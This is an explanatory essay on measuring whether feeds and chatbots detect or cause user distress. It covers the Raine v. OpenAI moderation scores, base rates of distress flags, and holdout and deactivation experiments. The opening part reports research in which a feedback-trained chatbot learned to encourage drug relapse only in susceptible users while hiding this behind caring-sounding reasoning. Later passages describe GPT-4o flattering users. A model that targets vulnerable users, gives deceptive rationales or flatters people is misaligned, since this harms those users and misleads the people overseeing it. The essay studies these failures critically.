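Sometimes a model's behaviour is enough to show that it distinguishes vulnerable people, without anyone inspecting its internals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model over several rounds to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but a minority, as small as 2%, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful act.

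After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible minority and gave the other users appropriate advice. In one comparison, the researchers presented two users who differed only in their described character, and the chatbot encouraged the susceptible one. The model produced no output identifying a user as susceptible. Training reinforced responding differently to the two groups because doing so earned more approval.

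The descriptions of susceptible users contained hints, for example that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The effect persisted when the researchers left gullibility out, so the exact hint doesn't seem to matter much. A bigger weakness is that language models played all the users and gave all the approval. Real people in trouble may give subtler cues and may not reward bad advice as reliably.

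When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests included no users like the ones it had learned to treat differently. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An investigator who relied on that reasoning would find repeated expressions of concern for the user.

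The obvious remedy is to compare matched users, and this can be combined with examining the model's activations. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) does both for language models that recommend books, films and games. The researchers give a model two prompts that are identical except for one sentence, such as whether the user is a woman or a man, and then compare the change in the recommendations with the change in the activations. An investigator could adapt this design to distress. If the activations changed but the recommendations did not, the model would hold information about the difference that did not affect those recommendations. If the recommendations also changed, the investigator would have evidence of unequal treatment even without a probe.

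### What it would take to probe a feed for regret

None of the recommender studies above looked for regret in a deployed feed's ranking model; they used public datasets or labels for things other than regret. Scale is probably not the obstacle. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions a live test of sparse embeddings on a recommender with around 100 million items, though the test was for saving storage. A company could have run a regret probe privately. Meta's survey model for Reels already takes the main ranking model's predictions as input, much as a probe takes activations, but it predicts interest rather than regret.

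An outside researcher could run a basic probe on saved embeddings, without the company's code or the ranking model's weights. The company would have to match the embeddings to volunteers who had answered questions about regret or distress at about the same time. It would also have to supply the raw usage records behind the embeddings, so that the researcher could check whether the embeddings predicted the volunteers' answers better than those records alone.

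The number of volunteers would be a constraint. If 3.1% of users have a serious problem, as Cheng and colleagues estimated for Facebook, 2,000 volunteers would include only about 62 such users. That is very few for fitting a probe to an embedding of 128 or more numbers and then testing it on new people. Regret is more common, and a researcher can ask about it after every session, but a thousand ratings from 20 people are weaker evidence about other users than one rating from each of a thousand people.

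The intervention test needs much more access. Someone has to run the ranking model as it stood on a particular date, with the same candidate posts and value formula, and feed it edited embeddings. They could do this on a copy, without changing what any user sees. The company could keep the model on its own servers, accept the researcher's edits and return the new order of posts. It would have to preserve the right version of the model, because later training can rearrange the embeddings and make the old probe's readings meaningless.

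A working probe would also create a new risk, because anyone holding it could estimate the distress of every user whose embedding they had, including people who never agreed to take part. Beková and Alves note that companies frequently share embeddings with outside service providers, partly because the numbers look meaningless. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that methods like theirs make sensitive traits easier to infer, and add that a company can use the same methods to find a sensitive direction and remove it. Removing a distress direction would protect Ines's privacy but leave less evidence for a later investigator.

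## Do chat assistants detect distress in their users?

OpenAI uses models to look for signs of distress in what ChatGPT users type, and it has published estimates of how many users show them. Distress is easier to detect in a chat than in a feed, because Ines may tell a chatbot that she can't see the point of anything, while a video app has to infer her mood from what she watches and when.

These models come much closer to measuring distress than a prediction head for "not interested" does. However, they estimate what a user's words already reveal and do not predict how the assistant's next reply will affect the user.

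### How a company scores a conversation

Suppose Ines types that sentence to ChatGPT. A moderation model returns a probability for each of several categories, perhaps 0.62 for self-harm and 0.01 for violence, and the company flags any message that scores above a threshold it has chosen. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old Californian, alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and image he sent in this way.

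A moderation model of this kind is an integrity classifier for private messages. If its only input is the message, it will give the same score whether the user is describing their own life or quoting a song.

Emotional reliance and loss of touch with reality are harder to recognise in a single message. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's detailed guides, which define the signs of each and the replies it wants ChatGPT to give. One guide covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signals such as isolated delusions. Another distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 clinicians supported the work, and OpenAI uses the guides to train ChatGPT and measure its performance.

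In September 2025, OpenAI was beginning to switch some conversations to slower "reasoning" models when it detected signs of acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The detection must therefore happen during the conversation, and an investigator could ask for a record of each switch.

The chat model's replies are another source of evidence, and reading them doesn't require a probe. In March 2025 Adam Raine asked ChatGPT whether it would consider him suicidal, and the reply described what he had told it as suicidal ideation. But a chatbot's remark about a user is not a calibrated estimate, and a model that tends to please people may offer false reassurance. In another suit, a *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam also used, called a man "level 10 in sanity" when his family wanted him to see a professional. A separate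 automated system later flagged the same man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. Two models in one product can thus give conflicting assessments of a user, and a lawyer who obtained only one set of records would be misled.

### Approval and time spent

ChatGPT is less clearly an engagement optimizer than Instagram's feed is. The best-known evidence concerns users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes the company as admitting that it had not allowed enough for changes in how people use the chatbot, and that the model's replies had therefore become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This suggests that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, though that is an inference from a short statement.

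Approval and engagement don't always rise together. Ines might approve of a correct answer to a chemistry question and then close the app. But flattery can raise both, and optimizing for approval can be dangerous by itself, as Williams and colleagues showed with a simulated therapy chatbot they trained. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that an OpenAI developer later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned".

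The Raine family's lawyers also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations, citing its memory of personal details, its expressions of empathy and its frequent offers to keep talking. They point to two changes to its rules, which Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time as an alleged loosening of safeguards. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then instructed it to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care.

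The instruction to keep talking would suit a company that wanted longer sessions, but it would also suit one whose advisers thought a flat refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. The reward OpenAI used in training would be better evidence of its motive, as would an experiment like Facebook's with P(Bad for the World), in which staff compared two versions and wrote down why they preferred one.

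By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. A company that cared only about time spent would be unlikely to do either. A user who is unhealthily attached to a chatbot probably returns to it every day, which looks like success on an ordinary engagement chart.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

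In the same post, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were. The last column below shows those rates applied to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
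| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

The February update has a newer user count but no newer rates, so the last column is based on the assumption that the rates had not changed. The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

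OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that small differences in measurement could change them greatly. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one calm user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.10%, two thirds of the 0.15% in the table. The true rate could also be higher, because a detector misses people who hide what they feel. The figures cover a single week, so presumably more people show one of these signs at some point in a year.

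The estimates show that OpenAI can count signs of distress across its users. None of the prediction lists published by the feed companies would allow such a count. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress. As OpenAI points out, some people in any very large group will be in distress.

OpenAI also reported how well ChatGPT responded. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, compliance rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and built the grader, so it was evaluating its own work, although clinicians who compared replies also preferred the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the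 time, so an automated verdict on a single reply is not conclusive.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose a chat company has 10,000 users, 1% of whom are in distress. Its detector flags 80% of the users in distress and mistakenly flags 5% of the others.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

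Only 80 of the 575 flagged users, about 14%, are in distress. The detector is quite good, but calm users outnumber distressed ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among calm users produces most of the flags. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% for suicidal planning, only 2% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct at that rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.12%.

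OpenAI says much the same in a footnote, comparing its detectors to a test for a rare disease that may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A high accuracy figure can hide poor detection of distress. The *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's documentation as saying that the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of messages. The 99.8% figure could still be impressive if it came from a test set with many more examples of self-harm. A court would need to know the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

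Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Showing a helpline number to all 575 people would briefly irritate the 495 who are calm. Mistakenly sending the police to those 495 people's homes would do serious harm. OpenAI already sends some safety notifications to parents of teenagers who use its parental controls, and in February 2026 it was planning a similar feature for adults who choose a trusted contact. Mistakenly alerting a parent or trusted contact would be worse than showing an unneeded helpline number, but less harmful than sending the police.

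### The scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They later amended the complaint.

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended such conversations or referred them to a human reviewer, just as it already blocked requests for copyrighted text, but chose not to.

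If the scores were calibrated, roughly 100 or more of the 181 higher-scoring messages would have been about self-harm, counting 158 of them at a minimum probability of 50% and the other 23 at 90%. The scores aren't needed to show that Adam was in distress, because he said so repeatedly and described several suicide attempts. They matter because they may record what OpenAI's software detected and when.

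The lawyers describe the tracking as happening in real time, but the paragraphs that list the scores do not explain how the lawyers got them. One score comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use. If the lawyers ran Adam's messages through it after his death, the results would show what OpenAI's tool could detect, not what OpenAI's servers had recorded while he was alive. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, and that doing so "would have revealed textbook warning signs". The "would have" suggests that, as far as they know, nobody had done it.

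The rise in flags does not by itself show that Adam's conversations had become darker, since much of it could have come from his using ChatGPT more. According to the same complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. If each chat was one message, both his use and his weekly flags grew very roughly tenfold, and the share of his messages that the system flagged may have stayed near 1%. Someone who writes ten times as much about self-harm needs help even if that share stays the same. A 1% share is also about twenty times the 0.05% that OpenAI later estimated for all messages, though the two figures come from different measurements.

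The last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations, and the moderation tool gave it a score of 0% for self-harm. The lawyers present this as a failure, given everything he had written before. OpenAI could reply that its moderation system did not detect the danger at the decisive moment, but the chat model acknowledged what he was asking about, which weakens that defence. The two models disagreed, as they did about the man whom GPT-4o called sane, but this time the moderation tool missed the danger.

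### Why repeated flags are not separate witnesses

A series of flags on one person should be stronger evidence than a single flag. In the example with 10,000 users, the odds that a user is in distress start at 1 to 99. A flag is 16 times as likely for a distressed user as for a calm one, because 0.80 divided by 0.05 is 16. If the detector checks the same user *k* times, flags them every time, and makes each mistake independently of the others, then

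odds of distress = (1/99) × 16ᵏ.

Two flags bring the probability to 72%, and three bring it to 98%. On that reasoning 377 flags would amount to certainty.

But the same thing can cause repeated false alarms. Suppose Ines is well and is writing a novel about a suicidal student. The detector may flag her because of the novel on Monday, and again on Tuesday and Wednesday. The table compares three assumptions about the false alarms, each with an overall rate of 5%.

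| Flags in a row | All mistakes independent | 1% of calm users always flagged, other mistakes independent | Same users always flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 72% | 36% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 34% | 14% |

In the last column, the detector flags the same 80 distressed and 495 calm people every time, so the second and third flags add no information. In the middle column, a group of 99 novelists keeps the probability of distress at around a third. The probability falls slightly after the third flag because the detector sometimes misses distressed users but always flags the novelists.

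The figure of 377 flags means little without the total number of messages and the detector's false-alarm rate per message. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of a calm person's messages, someone who sent 300 a day would collect about 105 false flags a week, far more than Adam's 20 or so. Real detectors presumably do much better than that on single messages.

A long record becomes convincing when it contains different kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam uploaded photographs of injuries, described earlier attempts, and by March was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. A novelist might produce hundreds of flagged messages, but would be much less likely to send pictures of fresh wounds. Adam's record is hard to dismiss more because these different kinds of evidence agree than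 because it contains 377 flagged messages.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* quotes its further defence that any harm was due at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, since the terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm.

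OpenAI said in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

None of these defences requires the moderation scores to be wrong. The referral defence even depends on detection, because ChatGPT presumably suggested help in response to apparent signs of distress. If it did so more than 100 times, OpenAI can hardly argue that ChatGPT never detected Adam's distress. The company can still deny that the replies caused his death, or that any employee knew about him. Someone could test the referral defence by checking what ChatGPT wrote after each moderation flag.

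Other plaintiffs have relied on OpenAI's flags in cases about violence. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and negligently failed to report it, according to Michigan Public (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those the states had just settled with Meta.

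In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December. There is no public report of a verdict or settlement in Raine, or of a ruling on what the moderation scores prove.

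## Does a predicted bad reaction mean the system caused harm?

A predicted bad reaction does not by itself show that a system caused harm. The prediction might be wrong about how often people react that way, or the reaction might have little to do with harm. Even if a model predicts regret perfectly, people might have felt just as much of it without the system.

### A 30% prediction and a 4-point effect

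Suppose Ines's video app has a model trained on surveys to predict how likely viewers are to say the next day that they regret watching a video. Over a million viewings, the average predicted chance of regret is 30%. The company surveys a random sample of the viewers, and 30% say they regret it. A lawyer might then tell a court that the app caused 300,000 regretted viewings, and cite the model's predictions as evidence.

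But the company also has a holdout whose feed shows videos in date order. In that group, people regret 26% of viewings. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Ranked feed | Date order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed regret | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| Regretted viewings per million | 300,000 | 260,000 | 40,000 |

Ranking accounts for 4 percentage points, or 40,000 of the million viewings. People would have regretted the other 260,000 even with a date-ordered feed, perhaps because they were tired or had an exam in the morning. The model predicts these regrets just as readily as the ones that ranking caused.

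We can't even tell from the predicted 30% whether ranking increases regret. If regret in the holdout had been 35%, ranking would have prevented 50,000 regretted viewings, and the model would still have predicted 30%.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the examiner counts regret per viewing or per person. Suppose the people with ranked feeds watch a million videos between them, while the same number of people in the holdout watch only 800,000. The holdout then has 208,000 regretted viewings, and the gap is 92,000 instead of the 40,000 it would be if both groups watched a million. A company would probably prefer to quote the rate per viewing. But the company assigned people to the holdout, not viewings, so regretted viewings per person is the better measure of what ranking did to them.

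Measuring small effects takes a lot of survey answers. With 2,000 answers from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 points, or roughly 12,000 to 68,000 viewings per million. At Kuaishou, where a million views produce fewer than 100 answers, collecting 2,000 would take more than 20 million views in each group. An outside researcher with a panel of volunteers can't collect data on that scale, though a large platform can.

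We also can't tell from the holdout whether ranking caused Ines's regret. If ranking never prevents regret, it caused 40,000 of the 300,000 regretted viewings, so the chance that it caused any given one is about 13%. But it could have caused 100,000 and prevented 60,000 others, which gives the same net increase of 40,000, and then the chance would be one in three. At the extreme, it could have caused all 300,000 and prevented a different 260,000. The survey and the holdout together are compatible with any chance from about 13% to 100%, so they are little help to a court deciding whether ranking more likely than not caused Ines's regret.

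Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define regret as the gap between the best option a person could have chosen alone and the option a system recommended. They use simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced without the recommendation. That is true of any one person on any one evening, but a holdout group that gets no recommendations can still be used to estimate the average effect. Uğurel and Yabe warn, however, that withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial concerns.

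### Checking the percentages

To check whether predicted regret is calibrated, an examiner groups the surveyed viewings by prediction and compares each group's predictions with its survey answers. As with TikTok's survey model, the overall average can hide large errors. The figures below are invented.

| Predicted regret | Answers | Regrets expected | Regrets reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
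| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The predicted total is right, even though the predictions for both groups are wrong. If most of Ines's videos had predictions of 10%, the log would understate her expected regret by half.

Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. A model that predicted 30% for every viewing would be calibrated if the true average was 30%, but it couldn't distinguish Ines from anyone else. An examiner needs to know how much the predictions vary as well as whether they are calibrated.

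Ranking can introduce a further error. Suppose two videos each carry a true 30% chance of regret, but the model predicts 20% for one and 40% for the other, which is correct on average. A value formula that penalises regret will favour the video marked 20%, so when Ines watches it, the log records 20% although her real chance of regret is 30%. Over many choices, predictions for the videos people see can be too low even if the model is right on average across all the candidates. The examiner should therefore test the predictions on videos the app chose to show, and not only on a general test set.

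### What users report and what the systems record

Even a well-calibrated model may predict an event that has little to do with harm. In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), whose results it could compare with its own records. In slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) reports that 51.6% of respondents had at least one bad experience in the previous seven days.

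That figure is not a rate of harm, because the survey's 22 issues included app crashes, too many ads, and too few people seeing one's posts, as well as bullying and unwanted sexual advances. But each person answered questions about only five of the 22, chosen at random, so the share who had experienced any of them was presumably higher.

Users reported very few of these experiences. Arturo Béjar, who worked on the survey, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021 that 51% of users had a bad experience in a week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of those reports led Instagram to remove the content. The email is in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023). On those figures, out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report one, and about 100 would get the content removed. A prediction head for reports would have only those 5,100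 users' reports to learn from.

Instagram's slides show that people most often blocked or muted the account instead, and that the next most common response was to close Instagram. A head that predicts blocks or mutes would capture some of these responses, but closing the app in response would look much like closing it to go to bed.

Another reason an integrity classifier misses bad experiences is that it is designed to detect rule violations. Béjar told Zuckerberg about a stranger who had written "Get back to the kitchen" under a post by Béjar's sixteen-year-old daughter. The comment upset her a great deal but did not come close to breaking the rules. He also points to a company presentation, based on 2018 data, in which users rated borderline content as just as harmful as content that broke the rules.

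In its complaint against Meta, the State of Tennessee alleges that the company used the low "prevalence" of rule-breaking content, meaning the share of views that contain it, to make Instagram look safe. Surveys give higher figures partly because they count the people who saw such content rather than the views. If 0.05% of views contain a violation and a person sees 2,000 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one violation is about 63%. A low prevalence figure can therefore be accurate even when most users correctly report seeing a violation that week.

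Surveys produce misleading numbers too. Béjar wrote in his email that 39.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had experienced negative comparison, meaning that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves. He later explained that the figure covered only those who had reported some bad experience. Since 54.1% of that age group had done so, the share of all 13-to-15-year-olds was about 21%. A model that predicted 21% would have been about right, but it would have looked badly wrong compared with the figure in the email.

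There is also a hint in the slides that Instagram had a prediction closer to harm than any objection head. The researchers planned to attach log data to the survey answers, including each user's number of "Hi NAC views" over seven days. Elsewhere in the slides, NAC means "negative experience content". The count came from a table of social comparison metrics, and the column beside it, for overall views, has a name containing "w_prediction". A model was probably already scoring posts for their tendency to make people feel worse, though this is inferred from the names of database columns. The researchers planned to break down the survey results by the count of Hi NAC views, which would have tested whether a high score went with worse experiences.

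### Why low scores do not show that a feed is safe

Meta later examined posts much like Ines's diet clips. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, describes an internal study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Meta asked them how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the content each teenager had seen over three months.

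The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more "eating disorder adjacent" content than the others did (10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3%). This category included posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating. These teenagers also saw more content in other sensitive categories, such as risky behaviour and cruelty (27%, compared with 13.6%).

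Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content, most of which was within the rules. The researchers did not find this especially surprising, because Meta had built those tools to catch violations and had only recently started on an algorithm for this kind of post. If a company defended itself by showing that classifiers built to catch violations had given Ines's diet clips low scores, the scores would provide almost no evidence that the clips were harmless.

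As with OpenAI's moderation tool, a system with a high published figure can still have a poor detection rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 92% for Instagram, meaning that about 92% of its enforcement is correct. Suppose a tool flags 15 out of 1,000 sensitive posts, plus one harmless post. Its precision is 94% (15 out of 16), but it has missed 985 sensitive posts.

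The study could not determine whether the posts made teenagers feel worse, because teenagers who already felt bad might have sought the posts out. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the research for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from search.

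Her point makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but a teenager who already dislikes her body may still linger on these posts, and the ranking model may respond by showing her more of them. In that case the distress came first, and the system still increased the exposure. Finding out whether the extra exposure then deepened the distress would require a holdout of similar teenagers. *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) reports that Justin McCrary, an expert for Meta, made the same objection to a psychologist's testimony in New Mexico.

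### What happens when people leave the app

The simplest experiment is to have people stop using the app. Meta and the survey firm Nielsen did this with Facebook in Project Mercury. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported lower feelings of "depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". Meta then called off further work, according to a filing by lawyers for American school districts. In the same filing, a staff researcher is quoted insisting that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The documents behind the filing were not public at the time, and the press accounts give no effect sizes.

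Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller reply reported in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said the study had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. He said Meta had designed the research to avoid such expectation effects, but ended it after a pilot showed that the approach didn't work.

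This objection is serious because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and researchers can't give them a placebo. A participant who is convinced that the app makes her miserable may report a better week because she expected one. But failing to rule out expectation effects doesn't show that they explain the whole result. Meta could have checked whether people with no prior view of Facebook also felt better, or used a measure that depends less on belief, such as sleep. Based on what is public, Project Mercury is weak evidence that a week without Facebook helps.

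Published experiments have also found that wellbeing improves when people leave social media, though the average effects are small. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A later experiment before the 2020 election found gains of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook for six weeks and 0.04 from leaving Instagram. Participants in these experiments also knew what they had given up, so Stone's objection applies to these results.

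After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* makes the much stronger argument that seven lines of research together give a "firm answer" on whether social media is safe for adolescents, and that cutting down improves mental health. The small averages don't refute this, since a few people could be gaining a lot. Those averages also come from adults, and Ines is nineteen.

The larger problem for a case about ranking is that leaving an app removes everything in it. Ines would lose the diet clips, but also her friends' messages, the notifications and the temptation to stay up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers ask three random groups whether they regret how they spent the evening.

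| Group | Regret the evening |
|---|---|
| App with ranked feed | 30% |
| App with feed in date order | 26% |
| No app | 20% |

Without the app, 20% of people would still have regretted the evening. The app adds 10 percentage points, 4 from ranking and 6 from everything else in it. A deactivation study measures all 10, so a plaintiff who used one to blame the ranking model would overstate its effect by a factor of two and a half. If the company tested only the ranking model and reported 4 points, it would leave out more than half of the app's effect.

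### What happens when only the feed changes

An experiment on the feed can avoid much of the bias from users' expectations, because users do not have to know which ranking they are seeing. It also isolates the effect of the part of the product that uses the predictions.

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter comes closest to the right comparison. It found that engagement ranking amplified divisive posts. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose to those in the chronological feed. Ordering posts by these stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have given people more posts from their own political side. The audit measured reactions to individual posts, not the effect of using such a feed for months.

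A much longer experiment found no effect on wellbeing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person got either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives, chosen at random. Some of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one added news from reliable outlets.

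Across the five alternative feeds, hostility between supporters of different parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, but their wellbeing did not change detectably. Most of the worsening came from the feeds with added news or with posts that challenged political stereotypes. A model that correctly predicted the rise in bad experiences would therefore have been a poor guide to wellbeing.

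The result doesn't show that ordinary ranking is harmless, because Stray, Baker and colleagues compared five new rankings with the existing ones and had no group without ranking. If all six feeds made people equally unhappy, the experiment would find no difference. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. Still, a study that could detect a change of 0.027 standard deviations in one outcome would probably have detected a change in wellbeing as large as the one from leaving Facebook. These changes to the feed therefore seem to matter less for wellbeing than leaving the app does.

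Other experiments have made the right comparison but measured different outcomes. Meta worked with academics to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and Stray, Baker and colleagues report that this had no effect on political attitudes. They also describe a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues, which switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on hostility between parties. Finding no effect on politics does not show whether a feed causes regret. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, in which researchers built the feeds and surveyed people every week. The questionnaire covered politics and how much people enjoyed the platform, but it had no scale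 for distress.

In 2021, Instagram was already using a suitable survey, BEEF, to compare ordinary users with a holdout group that had gone without one department's changes in the first half of that year. It chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported less exposure to disturbing violence and fewer problems posting, but more worries about privacy. Instagram found no other significant differences. Both groups had ranked feeds, so the comparison didn't measure the effect of ranking, but giving the same survey to a group without ranked feeds would have required no new method.

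### When people click on things they would rather not want

Without a survey or a holdout, an investigator might try to infer regret from behaviour. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain why this is difficult in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. A platform sees only the user's behaviour, which may result from either set.

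A simplified version uses one number. Suppose that after each video there is a probability *q* that impulse carries Ines on to the next one. Otherwise she stops to think, remembers that she would rather be asleep, and closes the app. The average number of videos she watches is then

1 / (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.8, she watches 5 videos. If the company finds more compulsive videos and *q* rises to 0.95, she watches 20. She values each video no more than before, and on reflection she judges every one of them worse than sleep, so her loss quadruples along with her watch time.

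Her friend Tom watches 20 videos because he likes them and then stops. His log could look exactly like Ines's. A model trained only on how long people watch would then make the same predictions for both, however much watch-time data it had.

In the full model, better videos can raise both engagement and happiness, while more compulsive videos can raise engagement but make users less happy. Engagement can also climb steadily until the user abruptly quits. Someone who looked only at Ines's engagement in the months before she deleted the app might conclude that she liked it more than ever.

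Some behaviour is more revealing because people choose it when they aren't being tempted. Ines might set a time limit in the afternoon, or delete the app before her exams. Cheng and colleagues found a higher rate of temporary deactivation among people with problematic Facebook use, which is consistent with this. People also leave for other reasons, so a model of deactivations would still need checking against what users say. Ines's judgement the next morning can also be wrong, since she may regret an evening of silly videos that did her good.

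Users can lose out even if they never act against their own judgement. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), simulated users are shown two items and always choose the one they like best, or do something else if they prefer that. Most prefer popular content, but a small minority would get far more from niche content. When that minority is small enough, a system that maximises engagement never shows the niche content. In one version of the model, users accept one of the two popular items about 84% of the time, so engagement looks healthy.

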